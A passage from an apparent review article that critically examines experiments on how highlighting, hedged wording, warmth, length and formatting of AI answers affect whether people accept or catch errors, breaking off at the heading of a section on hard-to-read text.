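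It is also a best case, because the edit model's marks were close to an answer key for this code. Programmers who had them still failed half the tests on average. In one task, the only mark was on a stray "0". Deleting the "0" made the program pass every test, but it would still have failed in one unusual case that the tests did not cover.

### Editing business documents

An experiment at the consulting company Accenture was closer to ordinary office work. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that Accenture's business research professionals used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI text. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, and could consult any sources and use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

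One group saw the drafts without marks. A second saw orange highlights on statements that might be untrue and a blue list of details from the prompt that the draft had left out. A third saw the same marks plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public sources. The group without marks missed 31% more errors than the other groups on the first summary and 10% more on the second, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The group without marks found 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for the group with orange and blue and 48% for the group with all three colours.

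The error figures are hard to interpret because they are relative. Missing 31% more errors could mean missing about 13 instead of 10 out of 15, or 13 instead of 10 out of 100. The figures for omissions are clearer and show a large effect. Omissions are also a different kind of problem. The tool listed the missing details below the draft, so readers only had to decide whether to include them. Without the list, they would have had to compare the prompt with the draft to notice that anything was missing.

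The purple marks seem to have slowed people down without any benefit. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer than the unmarked group on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, while those who saw only orange and blue took about as long as the unmarked group. Marks had no significant effect on people's trust in language models or their willingness to use them.

People who saw marks were also no more likely than those who didn't to say they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, an MIT researcher who worked on the experiment, suggests that users may overestimate their ability to spot AI errors. A simpler explanation is that the marks showed people where errors were without teaching them anything about errors, so they were right to report no greater awareness than the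 others. If so, people would lose the benefit once the marks were removed.

The researchers also planted errors that they did not mark with colour. These could have shown whether people with marks read the rest of the text less carefully, but the article does not report how often each group caught them, or how many people took part. The marks came from a mixture of algorithms and human judgment, so they may have been better than a purely automatic tool could produce.

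### Medical questions

The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues is the main evidence that marking doubtful passages can fail to help people find errors. The researchers gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer written in advance by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the answers were wrong. People could click links in the answer or search Google in a side panel before deciding.

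One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw individual words shaded red according to their generation probability, and could adjust how doubtful a word had to be before it was shaded. A third saw a diagram of the AI's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. A fourth saw a single score for the whole answer.

The paper's text and its results table disagree on some figures. The figures below come from the text, except for d′, which is calculated from the two acceptance rates with the formula given earlier.

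| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Correct final answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Scored reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 61.7% | 4.09 |

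Shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two changes cancelled out. The apparent rise in d′ is noise, since the paper's table gives 0.99 without shading and 0.97 with it. Unlike the general warning in the earlier worked example, shading made people more willing to accept answers, but it didn't change how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

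The scored reasoning steps, by contrast, reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share on which they searched the web from 34.2% to 24.7%. The link figures are less reliable than the search figures, because the paper's separate rates for right answers (11.8%) and wrong answers (20.4%) are both well below the overall 31.8%. People shown the diagram still searched the web more often when the answer was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram served as an internal check that replaced looking elsewhere.

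The reduction in checking did not measurably hurt accuracy, which suggests that checking did little good in the first place. The researchers had chosen questions that most lay people and popular search engines could not easily answer, and some of the links in the answers were broken. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right, the score expected from guessing.

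None of the three displays significantly changed how long people took or how they rated the AI system afterwards. Some people called the shaded words an "attention guide" and others called them "visual noise".

### Trust and satisfaction

Some researchers have asked people what they think of marked answers without testing whether the marks help them find errors. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an AI answer and a source text that they were to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer first, then six marked versions. One design coloured everything on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the doubtful parts, and a third attached a number to each part. Each design had two versions, one marking whole phrases and the other single terms.

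People preferred the design that coloured every phrase. In the first experiment, it raised trust in the AI system from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale, and the rating for how easy the answer was to check from 4.29 to 4.74. In the second, with longer texts and automatically calculated scores, trust rose from 2.75 to 3.67, but the small gain in ease of checking was not significant. Marking single terms worked less well in the second experiment. Putting numbers on them lowered the rating for ease of checking from 4.81 to 3.57, and people liked that design no better than plain text. Clutter is one likely reason, since 10 terms were marked in the first experiment and 17 or 39 in the second, depending on the topic.

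Higher trust may be reasonable even though about half of the content in the first experiment's answer was wrong. Participants were asked about the system that produced the answer, and a system that marks its own mistakes may earn more trust than one that leaves them unmarked. Most participants had noticed that the plain answer was inaccurate, and their trust rose when the marks matched their judgment. The few who had thought the answer accurate, 17 of 104 in the first experiment and 13 in the second, trusted the system less after seeing the marks.

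A designer would want that pattern, but Do and colleagues did not ask anyone to find an error or make a decision. They also built the scores from the known errors, so participants never saw a mark in the wrong place. Because everyone saw the plain answer first, some of the change may have come from rereading the text.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found the opposite effect on trust with a much larger sample. They showed AI search answers on nine topics, such as vaccines and inflation, to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. People who saw answers with highlighting that showed the AI's confidence trusted them less and were less willing to share them than people who saw the same text without highlighting. The drop was larger when the highlighting marked only low-confidence passages, in orange, than when it also marked high-confidence passages, in green.

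Li and Aral conclude that showing the AI's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their design supports a slightly narrower claim, since no version marked only high-confidence passages. Green marks reduced the effect of the orange ones but did not reverse it. This may be because even a favourable display of confidence reminds readers that the text could be wrong.

People who saw the marks also clicked less and spent less time on the answers than people who saw none, whereas the car shoppers slowed down and asked more questions. This may be because the shoppers needed a correct figure to make a choice, while Li and Aral's participants only had to read and give ratings, so they could respond to a doubtful passage by trusting it less and moving on. Li and Aral designed the marks to be independent of the quality of the information, so the experiment can't show whether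 the lost trust was deserved.

### Marks on quotations

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues asked 26 professionals, including journalists, film-makers and game designers, to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 research documents. Each person worked for 20 minutes with a plain version and 20 minutes with a version that underlined quotations in green if they closely matched their source, yellow if they partly matched, and red if they barely matched.

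The underlines were very accurate. The system marked 84 of the assistant's 1,340 quotations yellow or red. When the researchers checked these by hand, 79 were wrong, including 37 that the AI had invented. Only about 6% of the quotations were marked, and when errors are that rare, a detector that estimates whether claims are true would raise mostly false alarms. Looking up a quotation in a known set of documents is much easier.

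People pointed at citations an average of 21.4 times in the version with underlines, compared with 3.5 times in the plain version. But the plain version had only numbered badges to point at, while the underlined version also had every quotation. Of the 555 times people pointed at something in the underlined version, 525 were at underlines. The other 30 were at badges, or about 1.2 per person, compared with 3.5 in the plain version. How often people opened a source is a better sign of checking. This rose from 1.8 to 2.6 times per person, which was not statistically significant, though visits of under 30 seconds did increase.

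Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7, and people found the task easier. They also reported slightly more information overload and slightly less frustration, although neither change was quite statistically significant. The underlined version also added clickable quotations that opened the source at the right place, and a map of the documents, which few people used. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the colours and the links.

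People paid more attention to the doubtful quotations, pointing at each yellow or red underline 3.2 times on average, against 0.9 times for green. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished story ideas contained fewer false quotations, so the effect on errors is unknown. A green underline shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. Checking the wording can't detect problems such as the AI's answers on hydrogen, which one participant considered misleading, or the outdated sources that another noticed.

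### When the AI's confidence is misplaced

None of these experiments varied only the accuracy of the marks. The closest experiment put a label on the whole answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and then decided whether to change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

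On eight puzzles the AI's confidence was well calibrated, meaning here that right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence. On seven it was the reverse, and on the remaining five the AI expressed medium confidence. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the badly calibrated ones.

People were more likely to abandon their own right answer when the AI was confidently wrong, and they mostly kept their wrong answer when the AI was right but unsure. Fregosi and colleagues measure the second mistake with a ratio comparing keeping a wrong answer with switching to the AI's right one. The ratio was 0.54 for well-calibrated advice and 6.29 for badly calibrated advice.

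Despite this difference, people rated well-calibrated advice only slightly more useful than badly calibrated advice, at 2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale. The gap between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87) was five times as large. A company guided by such ratings would therefore have an incentive to make its AI sound confident, whether or not it was right.

The two conditions are extremes, and a real detector would fall somewhere between them. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice, so the two conditions used different puzzles, and a difference in difficulty may explain part of the 18-point gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The study reports no timings.

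### Why the results disagree

The experiments that measured people's decisions differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What the marks covered | How well they matched errors | How people could check | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Measurements | Well, on a question chosen for it | Ask again and usually get the right figure | 26% to 53–58% on the hard question |
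| Vasconcelos and colleagues, edit model | Code tokens | Very well | Run the tests | 38% to 50%, not significant |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, probability | Code tokens | Poorly | Run the tests | 38% to 30%, not significant |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | Statements and omissions | Unknown, with some human help | Any source, over 70 hours | Fewer errors missed |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Every word | Unmeasured, not selected for quality | Links and web search | None |
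| Fregosi and colleagues, well calibrated | Whole answer | Perfectly | Own reasoning | Up 20 points |
| Fregosi and colleagues, badly calibrated | Whole answer | In reverse | Own reasoning | Up 2 points |

The car shoppers and the people answering medical questions both saw marks based on generation probability, but only the shoppers benefited, so the method used to compute the marks does not by itself explain the disagreement. The marks also covered different kinds of content. A measurement has few synonyms, so a low probability for "47" is more likely to mean that the model does not know the number. In a medical explanation, much of the shading will reflect only the choice of wording. Designers who have only generation probability would therefore do better to mark numbers, names and dates than to shade everything.

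Colour is a weaker explanation. Adding green to red raised the car shoppers' accuracy on the hard question only from 53% to 58%, and it made them slower. At Accenture, purple marks on apparently sound text also slowed people down and brought no improvement. Li and Aral's results and the popularity of colouring every phrase suggest that green marks make people more comfortable. But green can't explain why people agreed more with the medical answers, because that display used only red.

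Of all the differences, the accuracy of the marks has the best support. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed only where the marks fell, keeping the code and the amount of colour the same, and the programmers worked faster when the marks were in the right places. Fregosi and colleagues kept the form of the label the same but varied whether it was warranted, and most of the benefit disappeared when it was not. Neither experiment is conclusive, but their results agree in direction across very different tasks.

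Ease of checking also matters, but less when the marks are accurate. If they are accurate, readers can reject whatever is marked without checking it. Less accurate marks can still help by showing readers what to check, as long as checking can settle the question. People solving the logic puzzles had no outside source to consult, but they could rely on the label to decide when to follow the AI. The car shoppers could check a marked figure with another query, which gave them the right one. People answering the medical questions had shading that may not have matched the errors and sources that did not give them clear answers, so the marks could not help in either way.

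Task difficulty seems to matter mainly because it affects how hard answers are to check. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that hard questions may have hidden any benefit of their displays. But people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the logic puzzles unaided, and well-calibrated labels still produced a large improvement. The car questions were tedious but not difficult, since people with an ordinary search engine got the hardest one right 93% of the time. Marks are likely to help most with questions like these, which people could answer themselves but often don't bother to.

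This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. An experiment could give people the same answers with accurate or inaccurate marks, and with sources that are easy or hard to consult. If the explanation is right, inaccurate marks should help only when the sources are easy to consult, while accurate marks should help either way.

The experiments also differ in what they measured. Among the climate storytellers, trust rose along with attention to doubtful passages, while Li and Aral's participants trusted less and also read less. Among people answering medical questions, shading changed how often they agreed with the AI but not their stated confidence in it. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors people catch.

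### What good marks look like

People's stated preferences are more consistent than the effects of highlighting on their decisions. They tend to like marks that are specific enough to act on but not so fine that they clutter the text. In the first experiment by Do and colleagues, 53% of participants preferred marks on phrases and 27% on single terms. Programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted marks precise enough to locate a problem, and preferred shading to exact probabilities. They also wanted to know why the tool had marked something and to be able to change its threshold.

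In the preference test, people favoured colouring every phrase, but both experiments that compared marking only doubtful text with marking all the text found that marking everything took more time and did not clearly improve results. For error detection, it makes sense to mark only the doubtful phrases. The main argument for green is that it distinguishes text that has passed a check from unchecked text, which a plain background can't do. That argument holds for quotations that the system has matched with a source, but it is much weaker when green means only that the model assigned its own words a high probability.

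Marks should also come with a link or explanation, so that readers don't have to work out for themselves what is wrong with a red phrase. The car shoppers had a search box beside the answer, and the climate storytellers could click a quotation to see it in its source. Accenture's staff could use any source they liked and had plenty of time. Some people in the medical study said they did not understand how the system had determined its certainty, which made the marks hard to act on.

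### Errors without marks

In all these experiments, much of the benefit depends on the errors being marked. Real detectors miss many errors, especially those that a model repeats with high confidence. On the puzzles, people were more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was confidently wrong than when it was wrong but unsure. Missed errors may have a similar effect if readers take unshaded text as approved. That could explain why people accepted more of the medical answers when some of the words were red, although Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this explanation.

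How much this matters depends on how many errors the detector marks. Let r be the share of errors with marks, a the share of those that readers catch, b the share of unmarked errors that readers catch, and c the share of errors they would catch if the text had no marks at all. Marks increase the number of errors caught only if

r × a + (1 − r) × b > c.

Suppose, in an invented example, that readers of plain text catch 40 of every 100 errors. A detector marks 55 of the 100, and readers catch half of those, or 27.5. To match plain text, they must also catch at least 12.5 of the 45 unmarked errors, or about 28%. If the marks make them relax so much that they catch fewer, readers catch fewer errors overall than they would in plain text. If readers of plain text catch only 25 of every 100 errors, about the rate for the car shoppers on the hard question, the marks help even if readers miss every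 unmarked error.

So readers who would otherwise check very little have the most to gain from marks, and those who already read carefully have more to lose. None of the experiments reports b, though Accenture's planted errors could have supplied it. The programmers' results come close to supplying it, since 87% of the tokens that the edit model left unmarked survived unchanged, compared with 79% of all tokens in code without marks. But the edit model had already marked the tokens most in need of correction, so the rest would have survived more often even if the programmers had read them just as carefully.

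## Does a plainer or more neutral writing style reduce misplaced trust?

Highlighting leaves an answer's prose unchanged, so any error the detector misses still reads as smoothly as the facts around it. Designers can also change the style itself. For example, style-neutral presentation shows the same content so that its length, tone, formatting and stated confidence don't mislead readers about its accuracy. The text is meant to be ordinary and readable, unlike hard-to-read type, which slows readers down on purpose, or a draft that looks deliberately unfinished.

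Designers can instead make style a reliable signal, for example by having a model write "I'm not sure" only when its confidence is low. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that the model hedges 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. It then hedges 18 answers, of which 8 (about 44%) are right. Of the 82 unhedged answers, 72 (about 88%) are right. If the model hedged right and wrong answers equally often, both groups would be 80% right and readers would learn nothing from the hedge.

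If a style doesn't vary with accuracy, readers can't use it to tell which answers are wrong. Changing the style should lead people to accept more answers, or fewer, whether those answers are right or wrong. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) should stay about the same, unless the new style also makes them read more closely or check more often. Experiments on single features of style mostly fit this expectation.

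### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether longer explanations make people believe an answer more. They showed 179 people exam and trivia questions, each with an answer and explanation from one of three older models, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. The explanations were long, short or minimal. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The minimal ones, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

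People rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be correct than those with short ones, and bare statements as least likely. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their ratings averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The bare statements also lacked reasoning, so the experiment varied content along with length. A reason gives readers some grounds for believing an answer more, but the models' reasons seem to have been about as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones.

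Shorter answers are not reliably safer, however. In a small workshop study, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that ChatGPT had written to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted an error in each of seven answers by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. They divided the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length. The table gives their estimates, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

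| Length of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 24.5% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 54.2% | 0.99 |
| Long | 79.5% | 30.7% | 0.32 |

With short answers, people accepted wrong conclusions slightly more often than right ones, which is why d′ is negative. A plausible reason is that readers could catch these errors only by noticing that the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning, and short answers gave them less reasoning to check it against.

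The evidence that one answer length works best is weak. The 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers rejected overlap, at 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. Friedman and colleagues also sorted the answers by length afterwards, so each length group contained different questions. Only seven answers were wrong, two or three in each group, so a single easy question could have produced the peak at medium length.

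Cutting an answer's length would probably lower people's confidence in it, but it can also remove what they need to find the mistake.

### Detail and confident wording

Answers can also seem reliable because they contain many specifics or sound sure. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied both in a preregistered experiment with 304 US adults. Participants used a slider to rate how much they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI response. Some responses gave one fact and one source, while others gave at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. Each response came in a hedged version ("I'm not sure"), an assertive version ("Undoubtedly") and a plain version with neither.

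Plain responses shifted beliefs towards the AI's position the most, by an average of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.2 for assertive responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. Plain wording also more than doubled the odds that people would switch sides, compared with hedged wording, while assertive wording had no significant effect on switching. Extra detail added an estimated 3.7 points to the shift in belief and also more than doubled the odds of a switch.

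The result counts against the idea that plain text is a safeguard. The plain version was the closest of the three to a neutral tone, and it was also the language model's default. Wu and colleagues suggest that a balanced tone may persuade without provoking resistance, though they didn't test that explanation. Phrases such as "without a doubt" may remind readers that someone is trying to convince them.

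Being persuaded often helped participants in this experiment, because the AI was always right on the factual claims. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. One drawback of hedging was that people moved away from the AI's position more often, after 22.7% of hedged responses compared with 17.6% of plain ones. Because the AI gave no wrong factual answers, the experiment can't show which style misleads people most.

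Detail is part of an answer's content as well as its style. Additional facts and sources are evidence if they are true, and readers should give them weight. A neutral presentation could remove words such as "undoubtedly" without changing the content, but removing facts would change it.

### Warmth

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. Their 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. For the warm version, the researchers had the chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, adding emotional words, emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser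 extension recorded which pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that warmth increases overreliance. But when the chatbot was right, warmth raised the odds of agreement by nearly the same factor, about 1.9 (p = 0.057). Only the first result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the two estimates are almost the same size. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, with little effect on their ability to tell good answers from bad.

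A warmer tone did not significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.347). Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the two other wrong answers. A cooler tone can therefore reduce overreliance without leading people to the right answer.

Tone also had no detectable effect on whether people checked other websites. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. This split suggests that checking was mostly a personal habit, so a change of tone seems unlikely to make people who never check start doing so. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open such sites, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so some of that trust may have come from the task itself.

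### Speech and the word "I"

Chatbots can also seem human because they speak aloud or refer to themselves as "I". *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested both features with 2,165 US adults. Each person asked a simulated chatbot 20 preset questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Everyone got the same answers, except that some began "Here's what I found" and others "Here's what the system found".

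People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings for answers about medications but lowered them for answers about careers. The researchers speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medications and like a person with an opinion on careers. Neither the voice nor the word "I" changed ratings of the system's overall trustworthiness, and neither generally changed how willing people said they were to check the answers elsewhere.

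Removing "I" is easy, and some voice assistants avoided it for years, but this evidence suggests that it has only a weak effect, which depends on the subject. People may have stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times, while the voice continued through the whole answer. The study collected only ratings and didn't ask anyone to find an error, so it doesn't show whether the extra belief that came with speech was misplaced.

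### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether wording could help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Before varying any explanations, they had shown 122 people the models' default ones. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. The default explanations left out most of the information about correctness contained in the models' probabilities.

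To put that information into words, the researchers first measured the model's confidence in each answer. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For short answers, they used P(True). They then prompted the model to explain the answer in three tones, beginning with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and selected one based on the confidence score. For GPT-3.5, they used "not sure" when confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that.

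The 179 participants saw tones assigned without regard to the model's confidence. To simulate this rule, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the tone happened to be the one the rule would have chosen. That is a reasonable method, but it can't show how people would react once they learned that the phrases reflected the model's confidence.

The table compares the results by AUROC and by calibration error. To calculate calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by group size. A calibration error of zero is perfect.

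| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

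Matched wording closed about one to two thirds of the gap in AUROC between people and models. People who read GPT-4o mini's matched explanations were even better calibrated than the model's own confidence, because the model tended to be underconfident on the trivia questions. None of the changes in length, warmth or voice helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much.

The true gain is probably smaller than the table shows, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on these same ratings. When they averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, so a little over half of the improvement remained.

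Better judgments about the answers also did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave their own answer after rating the model's, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who learn that an answer is doubtful therefore also need a way to find a better one.

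Changing the tone can also change the content, because prompting a model for reasons to doubt a correct answer can produce false ones. Asked about a moving cart that hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When prompted to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of this explanation also wrongly named linear momentum as the correct answer. Steyvers and colleagues also had models rewrite their default explanations in each tone. This made the hedges less formulaic, and the results with 81 more people were similar.

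UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, announced that language models "can be trained" to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty, but the experiment used only prompting. It prompted each model once for the answer and its confidence, and again for the explanation, which would roughly double the number of calls a product has to make. Because the wording follows the model's confidence, a wrong answer given with high confidence would still come with "I am sure".

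### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could act on their doubts by using any source they liked. Most saw answers from a fictional search assistant, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of those answers were wrong.

The experiment had four groups. One had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in a randomly chosen half of the answers. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same, so the experiment isolated the change of wording unusually well.

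| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct final answers | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weaker than this suggests. In a direct comparison of the two hedged groups, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges.

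Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group even gives the opposite ranking. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant drop. Among people who saw first-person hedges, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

One way to reconcile these results is that first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal hedges made them warier only of the hedged answer. When a wrong answer carried no hedge, people in the first-person group rejected it 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. These estimates come from separate statistical models, so small differences mean little. Participants' own explanations also fit this interpretation. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the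 AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, people accepted 92.2% of right answers and 56.4% of wrong ones without a hedge, and 89.2% and 48.0% with one. Their d′, a measure of discernment, barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.29. Impersonal hedges lowered d′ from 1.18 to 0.91. Like a general warning, the hedges changed how readily people accepted answers but did not make them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

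Hedging was worthwhile when half the answers were wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, these rates imply that a first-person hedge on a random answer helps only if more than about 26% of answers are wrong, and an impersonal hedge only if more than about 43% are. Few people would keep using a system that was wrong that often. Participants without AI did at least as well as those who had it.

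Hedges also led people to check more answers, an effect that a cutoff doesn't capture. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. If hedges prompt people to check, and hedged answers are more often wrong, hedging should improve decisions as well as beliefs. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues tested hedges that match the model's confidence with readers who are free to look things up.

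### Leaving out doubtful details

Readers may also take a precise detail, such as an exact year, as a sign that the model is reliable on the subject. The effect of detail in the experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that people do respond to specifics. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested designs that remove doubtful details from an answer. One replaced them with vaguer statements, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Another cut them and marked the gap. The experiment, with 148 people, compared these designs with the original answer and with highlighting.

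People trusted the vague and shortened answers more than the other designs and did not rate their quality lower. The extra trust may have been deserved, since the wrong details were gone. But human annotators had identified those details beforehand, and the researchers corrected the rewritten sentences by hand. An automatic detector would miss some errors, which would stay in precise wording and look more dependable beside the vague sentences. Vague answers are also less useful to someone who needs to know the city or the year.

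### Is any style neutral?

The experiments on tone rarely included a neutral style for comparison. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues rated the warmth of the "neutral" chatbot at 4.78 out of 7, above the middle of the scale, and the warm one at 5.66. The researchers had given the neutral chatbot no style instructions because GPT-4.1 already seemed fairly neutral on factual questions. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding warmth to a chatbot's usual style. A designer who wanted neutral answers would instead remove warmth from that style, which could have a smaller effect.

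The plain condition used by Wu and colleagues was also a model's default. A plain style, without obvious persuasive devices, can still persuade better than the alternatives. Readers may take its plainness as a sign of candour.

Hedging can backfire in the same way. Most of the participants Kim and colleagues asked about the hedges thought the AI had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought the AI had a motive, such as wanting "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". Kim and colleagues warn that someone spreading misinformation could add expressions of doubt to make it more convincing. If readers come to associate modest prose with honesty, they will give too much credit to wrong answers written modestly, as they now do to wrong answers written confidently.

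Designers can't tell whether a style is neutral just by reading the text. They have to show people the same right and wrong answers in different styles and compare how often people accept each answer in each style. A neutral style can make people less inclined to accept answers, as dropping the emojis and enthusiasm seems to have done in the warmth experiment, but they will then accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. A general warning has the same trade-off.

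Style also helps people understand a text. A clear, well-ordered explanation shows what the answer depends on, and a reader who can follow the reasoning is more likely to see where it fails. This may be why the medium-length answers worked best in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues. Removing everything that makes an answer pleasant to read may also make it harder to check.

### Formatting

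Headings, bullet points and bold type are perhaps the most visible form of polish in chatbot answers, and the evidence on them is the thinnest. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) analysed three collections of votes in which people chose between two chatbot answers to the same question. They compared pairs with similar meaning and measured nine features of style. The feature closest to formatting, which they call information presentation, increased the odds that people would prefer an answer by 16.0% in one collection and 23.7% in another, but had no significant effect in the third. Richer information had a much larger effect in two of the collections, increasing the odds by 68.3% and 88.6%.

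Such preferences are one reason some chatbot leaderboards adjust for style, but they don't show that formatting hides errors. People may like a bulleted answer because it is easier to use. None of the experiments described here tests whether people catch more errors when the formatting is removed from AI answers but the words stay the same. The warmth experiment came closest by adding emojis, but it also made the wording friendlier.

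The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could take a set of right and wrong answers, show each one to some people with headings, bullets and bold type and to others as plain paragraphs, and record how often each group accepts the right answers and the wrong ones. The result is hard to predict. The small effect of colour contrast in the trivia studies suggests that appearance alone may not change belief much. Bullets also split an answer into claims that readers can check one by one, so plain paragraphs could make errors harder to find.

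## Does making text harder to read make people check it more carefully?

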